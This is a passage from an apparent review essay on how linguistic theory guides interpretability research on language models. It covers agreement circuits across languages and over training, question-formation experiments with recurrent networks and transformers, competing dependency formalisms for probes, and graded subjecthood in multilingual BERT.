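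In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared 29 languages that differ in whether the verb changes to match its subject. They gave models a verb and a pronoun, asked for the present-tense form, and swapped the outputs of attention heads between prompts with different pronouns. The same heads tended to matter across the 24 languages with clear agreement. The pattern was less similar in the four without agreement, including Chinese, even though Chinese pronouns also distinguish "I" from "we". English was in between, but closer to the 24 when the verb needed its "-s".

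If the models shared only a representation of the subject's person and number, the results for Chinese should have looked more like those for the other languages. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because where the verb doesn't change, a swap can only make the same word slightly more or less probable, and these small effects may be noisier. The prompts were also closer to a textbook exercise than to ordinary sentences, and the subject was always a pronoun right next to the verb.

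The filler-gap results are less open to this objection. Gaps have no single word or obvious feature of meaning that corresponds to plurality in agreement, and the controls rule out the most likely shortcuts. The filler-gap results are therefore better evidence than the agreement results that a model can use something as abstract as a grammatical relation across constructions, although the transfer is incomplete.

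### How circuits change during training

If a model replaces separate habits with a general rule, the change might be visible during training. Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter one. At step 512 of 143,000, the models still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the larger model got both members of a sentence pair right 99% of the time, though this fell to 95% by the end of training.

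The mechanism kept changing after the behaviour had settled. The researchers ranked the neurons at the subject by how much each seemed to support the right verb, then counted how many were needed for the group to be at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Most important attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
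| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

Most of the neurons in the smaller groups had belonged to the earlier, larger ones. As the head in layer 13 took over, these neurons began to act through it instead. The groups also shrank in most runs of the smaller model, and the most important head changed in six of the ten runs.

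In one run, a sudden setback in training changed which neurons mattered for agreement. None of the 12 that mattered at step 50,000 were among the 30 that mattered at the end. The model still handled agreement just as well, so a behavioural test would have missed the change. A claim that certain neurons are the model's agreement rule would have been true for only part of its training.

Models learn different filler-gap constructions at different speeds. Kumon and Yanaka found that the mechanism for embedded questions was close to its final state by training step 4,000, while the one for the much rarer pseudo-clefts was still developing at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up using the same attention heads. This result fits the proposal that rare constructions come to rely on mechanisms the model developed for common ones, but we would also see it if both kinds used a general mechanism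 and the rare ones took longer to connect to it.

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, in which a model switches from memorising examples to using a simpler, more general method. They suggest that the early, scattered circuit provides a scaffold for the later one. If the early circuit was a collection of separate patterns for different constructions, the neurons that control the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" at step 2,000 should have little effect on the verb in sentences with relative clauses. Yao and colleagues ran that kind of test only on the final circuit.

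## Where the hypotheses come from: the role of linguistic theory

Yao and colleagues could isolate 18 neurons for agreement because they already knew which sentences to compare. They changed "key" to "keys" and measured the effect on the verb. To choose that comparison, one has to know that nouns have number and that a verb agrees in number with its subject. Any two sentences produce thousands of differences in a network's activations, and most of these are unrelated to the rule a researcher is studying.

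Linguistic theory narrows the search for linguistic structure in a language model by supplying categories to look for, such as "plural", and relations between words, such as the one between a subject and its verb. It also identifies pairs of rules that give the same result for most sentences but different results for a few unusual ones, which are the sentences worth testing.

Ordinary tests of language ability lack this guidance. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* cites SQuAD 2 and SuperGLUE, on which models overtook people within months of the benchmarks' release, although few researchers thought the underlying tasks were solved. Models can do well on such tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, for instance by calling two sentences contradictory whenever one contains a negation. A linguist who can state exactly what makes a sentence ungrammatical can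 write test sentences in which such shortcuts fail.

### Two rules for forming questions

An auxiliary is a verb such as "will", "can" or "does" that accompanies another verb. English speakers turn "The dog will run" into a question by moving the auxiliary to the front: "Will the dog run?" Two rules would produce this result. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main verb. They also agree on "The dog will chase the cat that can climb", but not on "The dog that can bark will run", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause:

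- First auxiliary: Can the dog that bark will run?
- Main auxiliary: Will the dog that can bark run?

Chomsky argued in 1971 that children may never hear a question of the second kind and must therefore have an innate preference for hierarchical rules. Whether or not that is true, researchers can use the contrast to test a network. They train it only on questions that fit both rules, then see what it does with questions where the rules give different results.

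McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, did this with a fragment of English that had a 66-word vocabulary and recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. They trained the networks to repeat some sentences and turn others into questions. Sentences like the one about the barking dog appeared only in the repetition task, so the training data never included their question forms.

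They trained 100 networks of each of six types on each of two versions of the language, and scored only the first word of the question. GRUs (relatives of the LSTM) with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. GRUs without attention and most of the LSTMs chose the first auxiliary nearly every time. The simplest networks had little preference and often produced an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence. All six types chose the main auxiliary more often when the language had subject-verb agreement, which gave them another clue to its structure. These results are more mixed than Futrell and Mahowald's summary that recurrent networks learned the linear rule.

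Even the GRUs with attention hardly ever produced a whole question correctly. Forming a question takes two steps, copying an auxiliary to the front and deleting the original. The table shows four of the patterns in these models' output, applied to the sentence about the dog.

| Copied to the front | Deleted | Result | Share of outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | will | Will the dog that can bark run? | 3 |
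| will | nothing | Will the dog that can bark will run? | 21 |
| will | can | Will the dog that bark will run? | 24 |
| can | can | Can the dog that bark will run? | 7 |

Another 10% of the outputs followed other combinations, and McCoy and colleagues could not analyse the remaining 35% in this way. English-speaking children often copy "will" and forget to delete it. But Crain and Nakayama, who studied children's questions in 1987, never observed the error in the third row. A network that makes this error picks the right auxiliary but follows neither of the rules the experiment was designed to compare.

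McCoy and colleagues also trained linear probes on the networks' activations. The probes could identify the main auxiliary in all the GRUs and LSTMs, including those that moved the first auxiliary instead. Those networks had the information needed for the hierarchical rule but did not follow it.

### Training on every word

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, asked whether the result depends on what a network learns to predict. McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks to produce the right output for each input. A language model learns to predict the input as well. If w₁ to w₁₁ are the words and punctuation of a statement plus a marker that asks for a question, and w₁₂ to w₂₁ are the question, its training minimises

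−Σ log P(wᵢ | all earlier words)

over all 21 items. Training a network only to produce the question uses the same sum but starts it at the twelfth.

They trained small transformers from scratch with five such objectives on five tasks. In each task, a linear rule and a hierarchical rule give the same answers on all the training data. Three of the tasks show how widely this kind of contrast applies.

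| Task | Test sentence | Linear rule chooses | Hierarchical rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a question | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | doesn't (first auxiliary) | does |
| Make it passive | The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans. | yak (second noun) | orangutans |
| Put it in the present | My zebra by the yaks swam. | swim (nearest noun) | swims |

Only the language-modelling objective led to strong hierarchical results on all the tasks. Networks trained on it averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%. When the network was trained to predict only the words of the question, the best version averaged 60%, though this objective could do as well as language modelling on German questions and on passives. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when it was trained to predict every word, but not when it was trained only to produce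 the question. The earlier failures therefore don't show what a recurrent network would learn if trained as a language model.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting every word favours hierarchy because a hierarchical grammar is the simplest good description of whole sentences. They tested this on agreement by writing several grammars and scoring each with

log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar)

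where the first term is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data better. One grammar simply listed every type of sentence, and another let any kind of word follow any other. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
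| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar scores best because it needs only 38 rules, while the linear grammar needs 63. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any order scores best. Transformers trained on the more varied sentences nearly always followed the hierarchical rule, while those trained on the 12 types followed neither rule more often than the other. The match between the grammar scores and the networks' behavior is suggestive, but it is based on only two sets of sentences.

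These networks had seen no ordinary text. Pretraining can also give a model a preference for hierarchical rules. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reports that Mueller and Linzen found this happens more readily when the model starts with simple language of the kind adults use with children.

### Whose grammar?

Linguists agree about how to form the question about the dog, but they disagree about how to draw the tree of even a simple sentence. A grammatical formalism is a system for describing sentence structure, and researchers who train a probe have to choose one. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares two formalisms that both describe a sentence as a set of dependencies between words. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words, such as nouns and main verbs,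 directly to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries. The two formalisms analyse "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" as follows.

| Word | Depends on, in UD | Depends on, in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| keys | table | are |
| to | cabinet | keys |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| are | table | nothing (top of the tree) |
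| on | table | are |
| table | nothing (top of the tree) | on |

In SUD, "keys" is the noun closest to "are" in the tree, so Hewitt and Manning could say that tree distance would let a network get agreement right despite attractors. In UD, however, "table" is closer to "are" than "keys" is.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on BERT and ELMo in 13 languages, using both UD and SUD. For BERT, the share of words the probe attached correctly was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher with UD on average. The difference was over 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but in Basque and Turkish the probe tended to do better with SUD.

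UD's advantage may come from the structural probe rather than from BERT using something like UD. SUD trees are usually taller, with an average of 5.9 links from the top to the lowest word against 4.2 for UD, and UD's advantage was larger in languages where SUD added more height (a correlation of 0.82). Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that the probe does poorly on links deep inside a tree. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained a full parser on top of BERT, letting BERT's own parameters change, it did about equally well with both formalisms, at 89.9% and 89.6%.

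"Syntax" can also mean different things in different experiments. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, distinguish the structure of a sentence from its coding properties, the visible means a language uses to signal that structure. English mainly uses word order to show who did what in "The dog chased the cat from the room". Finnish uses endings, as in "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta", so speakers can rearrange the words without changing their roles. The structure is much the same in both languages, but a test of sensitivity to word order would measure something much more important in English than in Finnish.

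By this standard, a perfect score on English agreement shows that a model has mastered one coding property, which usually involves choosing between two verb forms, but not that it has learned English syntax as a whole. Graichen and colleagues found similar disagreements over what counts as syntax. They treat negation and words like "ever" as syntactic, while another group of researchers assigns negation to reasoning and words like "ever" to semantics. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a model's syntax and both be right about what they measured.

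### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a probe finds no link between "keys" and "are". The model may not encode the relation, or it may encode it in a form the probe can't detect. UD, which doesn't link those two words directly, may also be the wrong formalism for this model. The result alone isn't enough to decide which assumption to give up.

Researchers can make progress by changing one assumption at a time. Kulmizev and colleagues changed the formalism while keeping the same model and probe, then kept the formalisms and replaced the probe with a parser. Ahuja and colleagues kept the task and changed how the network learned. Each comparison rules out one explanation, but more than one usually remains.

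Without such comparisons, researchers can explain similar results differently, as they did in experiments with scrambled sentences. Kulmizev and Nivre describe tests in which BERT kept 70–90% of its performance on language-understanding tasks when researchers shuffled, dropped or duplicated words. Sinha and colleagues inferred from similar results that models don't yet know syntax in a human-like way. Pham and colleagues thought instead that the tests might not require syntax. Kulmizev and Nivre add that insensitivity to word order wouldn't prove ignorance of syntax. Given "chases the cats the dog", for example, an English speaker can work out from the verb's ending alone that the dog is chasing the cats.

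They also separate three questions that researchers often conflate: whether a model does learn some part of syntax from its training, whether it can, and whether it needs to. One success is enough to show that a model can learn it, but no number of failures rules this out. For example, better-tuned networks soon overturned Linzen and colleagues' negative result for next-word prediction.

Theory also affects how much a failure matters. In the dispute over what networks can learn about gaps, critics pointed to the networks' failures on parasitic gaps. Futrell replies that formalisms differ on whether parasitic gaps need a mechanism beyond the ordinary link between a filler and its gap. If they do, a model could fail on them and still have learned the ordinary link. If one mechanism covers both, the same failure is stronger evidence that the model hasn't learned that link.

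### Finding only what one looks for

An experiment that compares two rules can fail to detect a third. Ahuja and colleagues switched off attention heads in their transformers, leaving the parameters unchanged, to search for subsets of heads that followed one rule. In a network that chose the right auxiliary only 30% of the time, one subset was right 100% of the time and another always followed the linear rule. Both kinds of subset remained through most of training, even as the whole network came closer to following the hierarchical rule.

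They also checked that the search wasn't creating these rules. The search found neither rule in networks with random parameters. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subset, even after trying 128 search settings.

But in transformers with a single attention head per layer, the search on average found neither rule, although these networks chose the main auxiliary about 70% of the time, more often than those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues leave open what these networks were doing. They may have used some procedure other than the linguist's two rules, or the two rules may have shared heads in a way that switching heads off can't separate.

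The choice of topics also narrows the evidence. Graichen and colleagues found that research clusters around phenomena that are easy to test with existing tools, especially in English. If a model organised part of its grammar in an unfamiliar way, most of the experiments in their review would not be designed to detect it.

### Features without labels

Sparse autoencoders find directions in a model's activations without being given any grammatical categories, so they can pick out a distinction that no linguist has proposed. But they produce only a list of numbered features and the words on which each is active, and someone still has to say what each feature stands for. When Marks and colleagues interpreted the agreement circuit in a Pythia model, they described its features in grammatical terms, such as the number of the subject and the start of a relative clause.

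The name a researcher gives a feature is a hypothesis about what it represents. For example, a feature that is active on "keys", "senators" and "children" could represent grammatical plurality or the idea of more than one thing. These usually go together, but "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is one pair, and "furniture" takes a singular verb however many chairs there are. A researcher who knows the difference can use both words to test whether the feature belongs to grammar or meaning, a question the label "plural" would otherwise obscure.

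A theory-led search can miss whatever the theory leaves out, while an unlabelled search can split a familiar category across so many features that nobody recognises it. It therefore makes sense to use unlabelled features to suggest hypotheses and contrasting sentences to test them.

### Results that went back to linguistics

A theory-led experiment can also allow for surprising results. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) uses a difference in how languages treat subjects. English has the same form, "she", in "She chased him" and "She laughed". In an ergative language such as Basque, the word for the one who laughs has the same form as the word for the one who is chased, as if English speakers said "Her laughed". A sentence with both a subject and an object doesn't show which system a language has.

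For each of 24 languages, they trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects in multilingual BERT's activations, using only sentences that had both. They then applied the classifiers to sentences like "The lawyer laughed", which have no object. The classifiers mostly labelled the nouns in these sentences as subjects, but less often in Basque and in Hindi and Urdu, which are partly ergative. The activations thus seem to reflect a property of the whole language that no single training sentence shows. But the effect was partial, and the classifiers also chose "subject" less often in Finnish and Estonian, which aren't ergative.

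Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another were right about 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained on the ergative languages were more likely to label nouns like "lawyer" as objects in other languages.

The classifiers' decisions varied with case, with passive voice and with whether the noun was animate. Papadimitriou and colleagues connect this to a long-standing view in functional linguistics, which explains grammar by how people use language. On this view, being a subject is a matter of degree, and a typical subject both performs the action and is what the sentence is about. "He" in "He kicked the ball" is a better example of a subject than "the lake" in "The lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze".

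The result gives linguists a working example of a system in which subjecthood could be graded, but it doesn't show whether subjecthood is graded in people. It may not even show that it is graded in BERT. Subjects of verbs with objects are often animate, so a classifier could learn to rely on animacy even if BERT also had a sharp, purely grammatical signal. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found a similar mixture of syntax and meaning in probes. An intervention on the verb would be better evidence of which signal BERT uses.

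Linguists can also use a model as a measuring instrument, without claiming that it knows any grammar. Many words can be both nouns and verbs, and linguists have long debated whether one use derives from the other. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* describes a study that used multilingual BERT to measure how much the two uses differ in meaning. In English, the noun and verb "work" are close in meaning, while the noun and verb "ring" are further apart. Measurements across 25 languages favoured the theory that one use derives from the other.

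### Are linguistic concepts indispensable?

Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or a model, has to use the concepts of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They compare linguistics to genetics. Mendel described how traits pass from parents to offspring long before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Later discoveries explained the patterns he found, and his description of them remained useful.

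They contrast this with a pessimistic view, which they find in parts of AI research, that networks are too complex for any theory people could understand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

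The pessimists may well be right that a complete explanation can't be short. No short set of rules finds the subject in every English sentence, and the circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand left most of the model's performance unexplained. But a partial explanation can still be short and useful, as Yao and colleagues' small circuit for agreement shows.

Linguistic distinctions have also predicted differences inside models that nobody designed to be there. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that grammatical errors register as surprising in earlier layers than errors of meaning do. This supports the claim that linguistic concepts are useful, which is weaker than the claim that they are indispensable. A new set of concepts would count against the stronger claim if it predicted a model's choice of verbs better than "subject" and "plural" do and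 wasn't just those categories renamed.
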